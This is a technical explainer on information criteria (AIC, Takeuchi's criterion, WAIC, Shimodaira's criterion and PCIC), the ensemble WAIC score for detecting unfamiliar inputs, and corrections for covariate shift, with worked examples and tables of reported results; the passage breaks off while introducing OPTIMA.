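Training fits the parameters to one set of examples, so the loss is on average lower on those examples than on new ones. Suppose we draw ten numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and fit a normal model with the same variance and an unknown mean. The fitted mean is the average of the ten numbers. Apart from a constant, the loss on a number is half its squared distance from the fitted mean.

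The true mean has an expected loss of 0.50 on any such numbers. The fitted mean has an average loss of 0.45 on the ten training numbers, because it sits in the middle of them, and 0.55 on new numbers, because it differs slightly from the true mean, which leaves a gap of 0.10 between the two losses.

In general, fitting $d$ parameters to $n$ examples lowers the training loss by about $d/(2n)$ and raises the loss on new data by the same amount. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds the difference back:

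$$\text{AIC} = \text{training loss} + \frac{d}{n}$$

In the example, $d/n$ is 1/10, which is exactly the gap. Statisticians usually multiply the formula by $2n$, which doesn't affect the ranking of models fitted to the same data. The correction is an approximation for large $n$, and it assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) notes that such assumptions mostly fail in practice, which makes the number of parameters a poor predictor of the gap.

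### Takeuchi's criterion for wrong models

If the ten numbers have variance 4 but the model still assumes 1, the fitted mean's loss (half the squared error) averages 1.8 on the training numbers and 2.2 on new ones. The gap has grown to 0.40, but AIC still adds 0.10.

Takeuchi's criterion, from 1976, replaces the parameter count with a quantity that depends on the data:

$$\text{TIC} = \text{training loss} + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{tr}\big(H^{-1}C\big)$$

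$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at the best parameters, and it measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from them. $C$ is the average outer product of the gradients of single examples, and it measures how much those gradients differ between examples. In the example, $H = 1$ and $C = 4$, so the formula gives the right correction, 4/10. If the model is right, $H$ equals $C$, the trace is $d$, and the formula reduces to AIC.

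For neural networks, the two matrices are hard to work with. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact calculation for ResNet-8, a very small image classifier, would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory. $H$ also has many eigenvalues close to zero, so its inverse is unstable or doesn't exist. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* keeps only the large eigenvalues.

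Naganuma and colleagues used approximations that need less computation and trained more than 5,000 networks of 12 designs on four datasets. The approximate criterion correlated well with the gap between training and validation loss for networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters throughout training. The correlation disappeared away from that regime. Their theory implies the same limit, because the derivation requires a unique best parameter setting and approximately normal errors around it.

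### Watanabe's criterion

The widely applicable information criterion, which Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, compares with cross-validation, needs neither matrix. It starts from a posterior over parameters. For a classifier,

$$\text{WAIC} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \text{Var}_w\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big]$$

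where the mean and the variance run over posterior samples $w$. The first term is the training loss of the averaged prediction. The second is large if plausible parameter settings disagree about the training examples.

The variance appears because of what happens when one leaves an example out. Write $L$ for the log-likelihood of example $i$ under a sampled $w$. Removing the example from the training set divides the posterior weight of each $w$ by $e^{L}$, and some algebra turns the loss on the held-out example into $\log \mathbb{E}_w[e^{-L}]$. With the example included, the loss is $-\log \mathbb{E}_w[e^{L}]$. To second order,

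$$\log \mathbb{E}_w[e^{-L}] \approx -\mathbb{E}_w[L] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_w[L], \qquad -\log \mathbb{E}_w[e^{L}] \approx -\mathbb{E}_w[L] - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_w[L]$$

The difference between the two is the variance. WAIC therefore approximates leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all examples but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each of the $n$ examples. Watanabe proves that the discrepancy between them shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. WAIC needs only one posterior instead of the $n$ that direct cross-validation needs.

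The ten numbers again serve as a check. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is normal with variance 1/10. The table gives expected values.

| | True variance 1 | True variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, fitted mean | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| AIC correction | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Takeuchi's correction, exact matrices | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Gap, averaged Bayesian prediction | 0.091 | 0.364 |
| WAIC correction | 0.095 | 0.365 |

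The variance term adjusts for a wrong model without requiring derivatives. More generally, in models with identifiable parameters, the variances summed over the training set approach, on average, Takeuchi's trace, which equals $d$ if the model is correct.

Cross-validation and WAIC are correct on average, but they can mislead for a particular training set. Watanabe shows that, to leading order, a model's excess loss on new data and its excess loss in cross-validation add up to a constant, where each excess is relative to the loss of the best possible parameters on the same data. A training set that happens to produce a worse model therefore tends to produce a better cross-validation result and a better WAIC.

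Published WAIC values also follow several conventions. *Covariate Informed Identification of Heterogeneity and Outliers in Longitudinal Data* (2026) multiplies the estimated log-likelihood by −2 and replaces the variance with twice the difference between the log of the mean likelihood and the mean log-likelihood. The two forms of the correction agree to second order, by the expansion above. The same paper computes two WAICs for one model, one with a likelihood that averages over each person's hidden group indicators and one with a likelihood that takes them as given. Comparing WAICs between papers is therefore risky even within ordinary statistics.

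### Parameters that the data can't identify

Suppose we write the unknown mean of the ten numbers as a product $ab$. The pairs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, ½) all give a mean of 2, so we can't distinguish them however much data we have. AIC's correction doubles because there are now two parameters instead of one. Takeuchi's criterion can't be computed because it requires the inverse of $H$, which doesn't exist. But the predictions depend only on the product, so the true gap stays about the same, as long as the true mean isn't zero. The variance term in WAIC also stays about the same, because it uses the parameters only through the log-likelihoods.

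If the true mean is zero, the correct pairs form two crossing lines, and the posterior near where they cross looks nothing like a normal distribution. Watanabe calls such models singular and uses algebraic geometry to show that WAIC still works for them, under some technical conditions.

Neural networks are singular for similar reasons. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, and a unit with zero outgoing weight can have any incoming weights. Watanabe's experiment fits a network with three hidden units to data that one unit could have produced, so the correct parameters form a surface rather than a single point.

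AIC's penalty for the number of parameters is absurdly large for these networks. VGG-16, the largest network in the study by Naganuma and colleagues, has about 134 million parameters. With 50,000 training pictures, AIC would add 2,680 nats per picture to the loss, while random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30 nats.

WAIC is the right criterion for such networks in theory, but Naganuma and colleagues point out that sampling the posterior of a large one takes too much computation. Watanabe also warns that WAIC and cross-validation may differ when the approximation to the posterior is poor. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which applies WAIC to Bayesian neural networks, adds that WAIC's variance term can be far too small when there is little data and the priors are weak.

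### None of these criteria measures a shift

AIC, Takeuchi's criterion and WAIC all estimate the loss on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Watanabe's theory assumes that the training examples and the test example are independent draws from one distribution.

The criteria use only the training data, so blurring the test pictures cannot change them. If new numbers in the first example came from a distribution centred three units away, the expected loss of the fitted mean would be 5.05, but AIC would still average 0.55.

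In practice, a low WAIC might still go with good performance under a shift. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* plots WAIC against the error of Bayesian networks on shifted data, in order to judge the networks before the new data arrive. The theory does not support such a link, so it would have to be checked for each kind of shift. When the shift is known, one can instead reweight the training examples, and Iba and Yano (2022) give a weighted criterion for that case in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions*.

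### The ensemble WAIC score

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used the name for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. They train several generative models on clean data and score a new input $x$ by

$$\text{score}(x) = \mathbb{E}_m[\log p_m(x)] - \text{Var}_m[\log p_m(x)]$$

where $m$ runs over the models. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. The intention is to penalise inputs whose likelihood depends heavily on which model one happens to ask, and so to repair the well-known failure in which a single model gives unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than clean ones.

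| | Watanabe's WAIC | Ensemble WAIC score |
|---|---|---|
| Data scored | All training examples, averaged | One new input |
| Likelihood, for image classifiers | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ |
| Sign | A loss, so lower is better | A log-likelihood, so higher is more familiar |
| First term | Log of the mean likelihood | Mean of the log-likelihoods |
| Models | Samples from a posterior | Independently trained networks |
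| Purpose of the variance | Corrects for overfitting | Penalises disagreement |

Choi and colleagues' formula differs from Watanabe's criterion in its sign, which is only a convention, and in its use of the mean of logs, which is also a minor difference. Iba and Yano describe a variant of Watanabe's criterion that uses the mean of logs too. The variant estimates the average loss of a single sampled model, while the original estimates the loss of the averaged prediction. Choi and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote. When averaged over the training data, their formula equals the variant with the sign reversed.

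Applying WAIC to a new input is a much bigger change. Watanabe subtracts the variance from the log-likelihood because each training example helped to choose the parameters, which makes its likelihood too high. A new input had no influence on the parameters, so its mean log-likelihood needs no correction, and Watanabe's theory gives no reason to subtract the variance.

Choi and colleagues also treat independently trained networks as approximate posterior samples. But the differences between these networks reflect random starting points and the order of the training examples, so their spread may be much wider or narrower than the posterior's.

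### Two inputs with the same mean

Five models score two inputs as follows. The variance divides by five.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihoods | −1, −3, 0, −2, 1 | −1.10, −0.90, −1.00, −1.05, −0.95 |
| Mean | −1 | −1 |
| Variance | 2 | 0.005 |
| Ensemble WAIC score | −3 | −1.005 |
| Log of the mean likelihood | −0.16 | −1.00 |

The models agree about B and disagree about A, so A's score is much lower. In the last row, we treat the ensemble as one model and average its densities, and A is the more probable input. This follows from the earlier expansion, in which the log of the mean likelihood is roughly the mean log-likelihood plus half the variance. Subtracting the variance is a separate decision to distrust inputs on which the models disagree, so a user who wants the ensemble's density for a new input should not do it.

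That decision can be sensible, but five models give only a rough estimate of the disagreement. If the log-likelihoods are normally distributed across models, the standard error of a variance estimated from five models is about 70% of the true variance.

### Units and normalising constants

Multiplying every log-likelihood by $c$ multiplies the mean by $c$ but the variance by $c^2$:

$$\text{score}_c(x) = c\,\mathbb{E}_m[\log p_m(x)] - c^2\,\text{Var}_m[\log p_m(x)]$$

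The choice of units can therefore reverse a ranking. If all five models give a third input, C, a log-likelihood of −2, then C scores −2 and ranks above A, which scores −3. If every log-likelihood is divided by ten, A scores −0.12 and ranks above C, which scores −0.20.

The effect is large for images, where some papers report the log-likelihood of the whole picture in nats and others report bits per dimension. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments with Glow, house numbers averaged 1.075 bits per dimension better than the CIFAR-10 test pictures, or about 2,290 nats per picture. For WAIC to reverse this ranking in nats, the variance for house numbers has to exceed the variance for CIFAR-10 by about 2,290. If the models agree about CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats across the models is enough, which is less than 1% of a house number's total log-likelihood. In bits per dimension, the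 required standard deviation is 1.04, or more than 40% of the total. The same ensemble could therefore separate the two datasets perfectly in nats and rank them the wrong way round in bits per dimension.

With log-sum-exp scores there is a further problem: each model $m$ has its own unknown $\log Z_m$, which enters the variance across models. With $S_m(x)$ for the score of model $m$,

$$\text{Var}_m[\log p_m(x)] = \text{Var}_m[S_m(x)] + \text{Var}_m[\log Z_m] - 2\,\text{Cov}_m[S_m(x), \log Z_m]$$

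The last term changes from input to input. Suppose five models have $\log Z$ of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| | Input D | Input E |
|---|---|---|
| True log-likelihoods | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 |
| True ensemble WAIC score | −1 | −4 |
| Log-sum-exp scores | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Same formula on log-sum-exp scores | −1 | 0 |

The models agree perfectly about D, but their log-sum-exp scores for it differ. They disagree about E, where their scores match, so the ranking of D and E flips. The problem is worse for ordinary classifiers, because each one also has its own free function $c(x)$.

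A term that depends on the input but is the same for every model cancels out of the variance across models, as Watanabe notes in one of his proofs. A change of coordinates adds such a term to the log-density, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection that densities depend on coordinates applies to the mean but not to the variance. The score contains both, so the objection still applies to it.

### The experiment of Choi and colleagues

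For CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues trained five Glow models on the full training set from different random starting points, for 200,000 steps each. Flows give normalised densities, so no $\log Z$ term was needed. They compared the ensemble with one model's likelihood and with ODIN, a detector that uses a classifier's highest probability after changing the temperature and slightly perturbing the input. They also compared it with a score based on how far a picture's Glow vector lies from the shell of radius 55.4 where typical vectors should fall. The table gives the AUROC for separating other inputs from CIFAR-10 test pictures.

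| Compared with CIFAR-10 | ODIN | Distance from shell | One model's likelihood | Ensemble WAIC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.9 | 74.4 | 7.5 | 100 |
| Celebrity faces | 85.7 | 22.9 | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 98.5 | 12.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Uniform noise | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Horizontal flips | 50.1 | 46.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Vertical flips | 84.2 | 44.0 | 50.6 | 50.4 |

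The jump from 7.5 to 100 on house numbers made the paper known. For transformed inputs, the last two rows matter more, because only they contain altered versions of the clean pictures with the labels unchanged. Missing a horizontal flip is not a serious failure, since a mirrored horse is still an ordinary picture of a horse. An upside-down horse is unusual, and ODIN usually detected it, while the ensemble score stayed at chance.

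Flips were easier to detect in small grayscale images, where the models were variational autoencoders, but the ensemble helped only moderately. With models trained on images of clothing, it raised the AUROC from 66.8 to 74.0 for vertical flips and from 59.4 to 62.4 for horizontal ones. The gain was larger for handwritten digits, from 42.3 to 76.6. On a set of credit card transactions, where half the test cases were fraudulent, the ensemble reached 94.7 and a single model 94.6.

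Choi and colleagues were openly puzzled by their success and counted the puzzle among the paper's contributions. An input can have a high likelihood and still be highly atypical, and subtracting a variance shouldn't cure that. They fitted ten Gaussians to overlapping samples from one Gaussian and found that the score, like the likelihood, falls steadily with distance from the centre. The algebra agrees. If the fitted means vary with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates, then for unit-variance Gaussians

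$$\text{Var}_m[\log p_m(x)] = s^2\|x\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,s^4$$

with $x$ measured from the centre. An input too close to the centre has a high mean and a low variance, so both terms make it look familiar. Glow places house numbers closer to the centre than CIFAR-10 pictures, so the score should have failed on them.

Choi and colleagues found that the distance of the Glow vectors from the centre varied more between models for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10. They suggest that the likelihood a model assigns to very different pictures is sensitive to its random start and settings. This describes where the variance in their ensemble came from, but gives no reason to expect the same variance in another ensemble.

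### Attempts to repeat the result

In their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and computed WAIC scores. Images of house numbers scored about the same as CIFAR-10 images or higher, so the score could not pick them out. Neither using Choi and colleagues' optimiser nor stopping training early made a difference. Nalisnick and colleagues also object that nobody has rigorously shown why the score should measure how well an input fits the model.

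Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ensembles of five models of other kinds: PixelCNN++ for images, and a recurrent network for DNA sequences from bacteria, where the unfamiliar inputs came from newly discovered groups. The AUROCs were:

| Clean data and unfamiliar data | One model's likelihood | Ensemble WAIC score | Ratio to a background model |
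|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 9.5 | 14.6 | 93.0 |
| Clothing, handwritten digits | 8.9 | 22.1 | 99.4 |
| Known bacteria, new bacteria | 62.6 | 62.8 | 75.5 |

Subtracting the variance helped a little, but the ranking stayed backwards on both image pairs. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) also found little benefit. In two comparisons involving house numbers, the AUROC rose from 6 to 14 in one and fell from 43 to 33 in the other, and the ensemble score had a worse average rank than the plain likelihood.

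*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) looked at the variance directly. It trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 by flow matching, a newer way of fitting generative models, and found that the variances for house numbers and CIFAR-10 overlapped heavily. It suggests that this happens because flow matching gives much more stable likelihoods than Glow. If so, better training can make the score worse, because the score depends on disagreement between the models.

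*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) lists AUROCs of 0.766, 0.796 and 1.000 for the ensemble score in a comparison table. These match the figures of Choi and colleagues to the last digit, so they were probably copied from the original results and don't independently confirm them.

*Resultant* (2024) tries to supply the missing argument. It compares the ensemble score with the likelihood of a representative model whose log-likelihood equals the ensemble's mean. The means cancel, so the score's advantage is the average variance on unfamiliar inputs minus the average variance on clean ones. But the experiments cast doubt on whether this difference is positive. Even if it is, it may be too small to outweigh a gap of about 2,290 nats in the mean.

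The perfect separation of house numbers therefore seems specific to one set of Glow models. This is less surprising given the arithmetic on units, since a disagreement of about 1% between models can determine the ranking. Anyone using the score should check, on clean pictures and labelled examples of the expected shift, that the variance is higher for the shifted pictures, and should state the units.

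## Information criteria corrected for a known shift in the inputs

AIC, Takeuchi's criterion and WAIC estimate the loss on new data from the training distribution. We can adapt them to covariate shift if we know the density ratio,

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

which is above 1 for inputs that are more common in the test data than in the training data.

### Weighting the training examples

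Suppose a quarter of the training pictures are blurred and three quarters of the test pictures are. If nothing else changes, the density ratio is 3 for a blurred picture and 1/3 for a sharp one. The table shows a fixed classifier's loss on four pictures from the training distribution.

| Picture | Loss | Density ratio | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.03 |
| Sharp | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.07 |
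| Sharp | 0.30 | 1/3 | 0.10 |
| Blurred | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Average | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |

If these losses are typical, the classifier's loss on the test distribution is 1/4 × 0.20 + 3/4 × 1.00 = 0.80, which is the weighted average. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[r(x) \log p(y \mid x)] = \int p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}[\log p(y \mid x)]\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\log p(y \mid x)]$$

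The training density cancels, and the inner expectation is the same for both distributions because covariate shift doesn't change how labels depend on inputs.

The weighted average is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. About 32% of samples of four contain no blurred pictures, and the estimate is then about 0.07. A sample with two blurred pictures gives an estimate of about 1.53.

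Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, apply these weights to the held-out losses in cross-validation. They prove that the resulting estimate of test loss is almost unbiased for any loss, model or training method, as long as the density ratio is known and finite. The small bias remains because each model in cross-validation trains on slightly fewer examples than the final one.

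### Shimodaira's criterion

Cross-validation requires training the model repeatedly. The weighted log-likelihood of the training examples needs only one fit, but it is too high, like any score on training data. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) derives a correction.

The criterion allows one weight for fitting and another for evaluation. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that maximise $\sum_i w(x_i) \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$ for some choice of fitting weights $w$. The evaluation always uses the density ratio $r$. As Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, restate it, the criterion is

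$$\text{IC} = -2\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i) \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \hat\theta) + 2\,\text{tr}\big(J_w H_w^{-1}\big)$$

with

$$J_w = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[r(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial \big(w(x)\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\big)}{\partial \theta^\top}\right], \qquad H_w = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{\partial^2 \big(w(x)\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\big)}{\partial \theta\,\partial \theta^\top}\right]$$

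where the derivatives are those at the parameters that $\hat\theta$ approaches as the training set grows. $H_w$ is negative because a log-likelihood curves downwards at its maximum, and $J_w$ is negative because of the minus sign in front. The trace is therefore positive.

The trace measures how much each example influences its own log-likelihood. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s log-likelihood. Including the example in the training set moves the fitted parameters by about $-H_w^{-1} g_i\, w(x_i)/n$, which raises its log-likelihood by $g_i^\top$ times that move. Multiplying this increase by $r(x_i)$ and averaging over the examples gives an excess of $\text{tr}(J_w H_w^{-1})/n$. We add this excess to the weighted training loss to estimate the loss on test inputs, then multiply the sum by $2n$ to get the criterion.

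If all the weights are 1, $-J_w$ and $-H_w$ are the matrices $C$ and $H$ of Takeuchi's criterion. The minus signs cancel in the trace, so $\text{IC}/2n$ equals Takeuchi's formula.

*Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation* develops a related criterion for mixed models, which combine effects common to all the data with effects specific to each group.

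### How strongly to weight

Weighting examples by the full density ratio $r(x)$ fits the model to the right distribution, but the fit then relies heavily on a few examples. A common compromise is to use the weights $w(x) = r(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting).

Suppose the task is to predict a number for each picture. The numbers average 0 for sharp pictures and 1 for blurred ones, with variance 1 in each group, but the model ignores blur and fits a single mean. The best single mean for the test set is 0.75, since three quarters of its pictures are blurred. The table gives the expected loss above that of the best mean when exactly a quarter of the training pictures are blurred. In the last two columns, the numbers instead have the same average for both kinds of picture, so the model is correct.

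| $\lambda$ | Averages differ, 8 examples | Averages differ, 100 examples | Averages equal, 8 examples | Averages equal, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.083 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.012 | 0.146 | 0.012 |

Without weighting, the wrong model keeps a bias that more data can't remove. Full weighting removes the bias but makes the fitted mean less precise, so that 100 weighted examples give the same precision as 43 unweighted ones. More generally, Shimodaira shows that for large samples the density ratio is the best weight unless the model is right, in which case equal weights are best. For moderate samples the best choice lies in between, and Shimodaira selects it by minimising the criterion. The criterion's values for different $\lambda$ are comparable because the evaluation weights stay the same.

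Sugiyama and colleagues tested ways of choosing $\lambda$ by fitting a straight line to 150 points from a curve, with training inputs centred at 1 and test inputs at 2. The mean test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. The best $\lambda$ for each sample would have given 0.069.

The gains were smaller on 14 sets of brain recordings, where a classifier had to tell two kinds of signal apart. When Sugiyama and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by weighted cross-validation, the classifier made fewer errors than without weighting on five sets, made more on one, and tied on the rest. Even the $\lambda$ that proved best in hindsight helped on only eight sets. The inputs had two to six dimensions, few enough to estimate the densities by fitting a Gaussian to each distribution.

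Kimura and Hino place $r^\lambda$ in a larger family with a further parameter $\alpha$:

$$w(x) = \left[1 - \lambda + \lambda\, r(x)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{2}}\right]^{\frac{2}{1-\alpha}}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes $r^\lambda$. At $\alpha = 3$, it gives another known scheme, in which no weight can exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$. The two schemes differ most at extreme density ratios. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an example with a ratio of 1,000 gets a weight of 32 under the power scheme and 2 under the capped one.

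Kimura and Hino tested regression by fitting a straight line to a parabola. The mean squared error was 160.2 without weights and 33.8 with full weights. It was 31.1 with the power scheme, 30.0 with the capped scheme, and 28.4 with the larger family when they chose both parameters by the information criterion. The standard deviations over ten trials were between 2 and 4, so most of the improvement came from using weights at all rather than from the choice of scheme.

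In classification, full weighting sometimes raised the error rate, from 38.3% to 41.2% on a breast cancer dataset and from 33.2% to 37.2% on a diabetes dataset. This is unsurprising, because Kimura and Hino sorted examples into training and test sets by a rule under which the density ratio changes by a factor of $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million, for each standard deviation along a random direction. A handful of examples can then dominate the fit. Their larger family had the lowest error on all five datasets in the main comparison, but they chose its parameters there by weighted validation loss, since the criterion doesn't work for complicated nonparametric models.

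### The posterior covariance criterion

Shimodaira's criterion has the same practical problem as Takeuchi's, because it needs the inverse of a matrix that may have none. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, avoid the matrices by extending WAIC instead. They draw samples of $\theta$ from a weighted posterior, proportional to the prior times $\exp \sum_i s_i(\theta)$, where $s_i(\theta) = r(x_i)^\lambda \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$ is the log-likelihood used for fitting. The criterion, PCIC, is

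$$\text{PCIC} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i) \log \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)\,\text{Cov}_\theta\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta),\, s_i(\theta)\big]$$

where the expectation and covariance run over the posterior samples.

The covariance replaces WAIC's variance because fitting and evaluation now use different functions. Leaving example $i$ out of the training set removes $s_i$ from the exponent. In their later work on arbitrary losses, Iba and Yano use a standard sensitivity formula to show that this lowers the posterior mean of any quantity by about its covariance with $s_i$. When that quantity is the example's own log-likelihood, the covariance is the correction for having trained on the example.

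Here $s_i$ is just a multiple of the log-likelihood, so the covariance is $r(x_i)^\lambda$ times its variance. The whole correction is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)^{1+\lambda}\,\text{Var}_\theta\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big]$$

When all ratios equal 1, the correction is WAIC's variance term. In the four-picture example, full weighting multiplies the variance by nine for a blurred picture and by one ninth for a sharp one. In models with an approximately normal posterior, the correction approaches Shimodaira's trace divided by $n$. Iba and Yano prove that PCIC is also right on average for singular models, under technical conditions that include weights bounded above and away from zero.

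They tested PCIC on 50 noisy points from a wavy curve, with training inputs spread widely around 0 and test inputs concentrated near 0.5. For a straight-line model, PCIC stayed close to the actual test loss as they varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 2, but WAIC did not follow the changes in test loss. They then used a model with a single ReLU unit, whose posterior was visibly far from normal, and chose $\lambda$ from 0, 0.5 and 1. Choosing $\lambda$ by PCIC gave average test losses very close to the best possible, while choosing it by WAIC gave losses further from the best.

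In a third example, Iba and Yano estimated the effects of six treatments from 50 simulated individuals, weighting each one by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. PCIC nearly matched an existing criterion designed for linear regression with known variance.

These are easy cases for weighting. In the curve-fitting experiments, the input is a single number, the density ratio never exceeds 3.8, and Iba and Yano knew the ratio exactly.

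### When ordinary maximum likelihood is enough

In the columns of the table where the model is correct, weighting only adds noise. Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that a correct model needs no weights in large samples. The true label probabilities have the lowest expected loss at every input, so parameters that produce them everywhere are best for the training inputs and for any other distribution of inputs.

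Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to finite samples. They show that for a correct parametric model, no method that learns from the labelled training data can beat ordinary maximum likelihood in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The result doesn't require a bounded density ratio. The excess loss on the test inputs is of order

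$$\frac{1}{n}\,\text{tr}\big(I_{\text{test}}\, I_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

up to a logarithmic factor. $I_{\text{train}}$ and $I_{\text{test}}$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much inputs from each distribution reveal about the parameters. For linear regression on $d$ standard normal inputs whose mean then moves by a distance $a$, the trace is $d + a^2$. With ten inputs and a move of 5, it rises from 10 to 35, so the model needs about 3.5 times as many examples for the same excess loss. The shift is still costly, but weighting can't reduce the cost.

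When the model is wrong, Ge and colleagues find cases where ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters and the weighted version converges to the right ones. But their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio.

They argue that modern networks are flexible enough to count as approximately correct, but this is doubtful for a network trained on clean pictures and tested on blurred ones. The theorem requires the training data to determine all the parameters, so that $I_{\text{train}}$ has an inverse. This condition fails even in linear regression if one pixel is black in every training picture, because the data then contain no information about that pixel's coefficient. Similarly, a network can give the true probabilities on every clean picture and arbitrary ones on blurred pictures.

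### Blurred and rotated pictures

If the training data contain no blurred pictures, the density ratio of every blurred picture is infinite. However, no training example carries that weight, so the formulas still give a finite number. In the four-picture example, removing blur from the training distribution gives each sharp picture a ratio of 1/4. The estimated test loss is then 1/4 × 0.20 = 0.05, although the true loss is still 0.80. If every test picture is blurred, the weights and the estimated loss are all zero. One simple check is whether the average weight over the training data is close to 1, as it should be.

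The theory excludes this situation. Kimura and Hino's definition of covariate shift requires the training distribution to cover every input that can occur in testing. Sugiyama and colleagues describe their setting as "weak" extrapolation, into regions where training examples are scarce but present.

Coverage alone isn't enough in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a picture made of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, cutting the contrast by 10% leaves every picture possible. But a typical clean picture has a density ratio of around $10^{-16}$, and the average squared ratio is about $3 \times 10^{24}$, so we would need roughly that many clean pictures to match the precision of one picture with reduced contrast. A better estimate of the density ratio wouldn't help, because we already know both densities exactly.

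Researchers can instead compute the weights from a network's features, which have fewer dimensions than the inputs. This assumes that labels depend on the features in the same way before and after the shift, and it misses any change in the inputs that doesn't affect the features.

Weighting also fails if the transformation changes $p(y \mid x)$. For example, an upside-down 6 keeps the label 6 in the test set, but training examples of that shape have the label 9. The density ratio depends only on the image, so it can give those examples more weight but can't change their labels. A classifier that classifies every 9 correctly would have a low estimated loss but a high actual loss on the test set.

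For a known augmentation, it is usually simpler to compute the predictive log-likelihood directly on transformed held-out pictures. This needs no density ratio or correction for overfitting, though it too assumes the labels remain correct.

The weighted criteria are more useful when the training set already includes transformed pictures and only their share changes. If blurred photographs go from 5% of the data to 50%, the ratios are 10 for blurred photographs and 0.53 for the rest, and 50,000 training pictures give about as much precision as 9,500 from the new mixture.

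### Augmented copies are not new observations

Adding transformed copies to the training set would solve the coverage problem but violate the information criteria's assumption that examples are independent. Five rotated versions of one photograph show the same object, often with the same background and the same labelling mistake.

Entering each of the ten numbers from a normal distribution five times shows the effect in its extreme form. The fitted mean, its training loss and its loss on new numbers stay the same, so the true gap is still 0.10. AIC now divides by 50 instead of 10, so it adds only 0.02. WAIC's correction falls from 0.095 to 0.018, because the copies count as new evidence and make the posterior too narrow. Cross-validation that leaves out one copy at a time also fails, because four identical copies remain in the training set.

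Rotated or blurred copies differ somewhat, so they can add information. If the gradients of the five copies of each picture have a correlation of 0.9, the 50 examples carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. One remedy is to treat each original picture as the unit, leaving out all its copies together in cross-validation and summing their gradients before computing the matrices in Takeuchi's or Shimodaira's criterion.

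Multiplying the likelihoods of $K$ augmented copies of a picture is roughly the same as raising the original picture's likelihood to the power $K$. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (Matymov, Tran and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a normal approximation, this divides the posterior covariance by $K$.

Their method, OPTIMA, instead averages the probability of the label over random transformations $T_\gamma$:

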